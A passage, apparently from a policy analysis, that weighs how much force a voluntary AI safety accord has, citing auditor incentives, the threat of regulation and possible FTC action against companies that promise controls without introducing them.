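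The accord mostly changes beliefs, and it may not change them much. According to Baker Botts, the audit reports go to the company's own directors, so a rival would learn little from them about whether it is safe to slow down. The auditor also depends on the company for its fee and may lose a client by being too strict, whereas an insurer that overlooks a danger may have to pay for the damage. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, fairly asks who will audit the auditors, though she runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out.

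The accord would have more force if the companies expected a failure to lead to binding rules. Trout reports that a standing threat of regulation helped keep the nuclear industry's self-regulation effective. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, but Baker Botts points out that the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation. A more immediate threat may come from the Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The commission could have a case against a company that publicly promises controls and does not introduce them.
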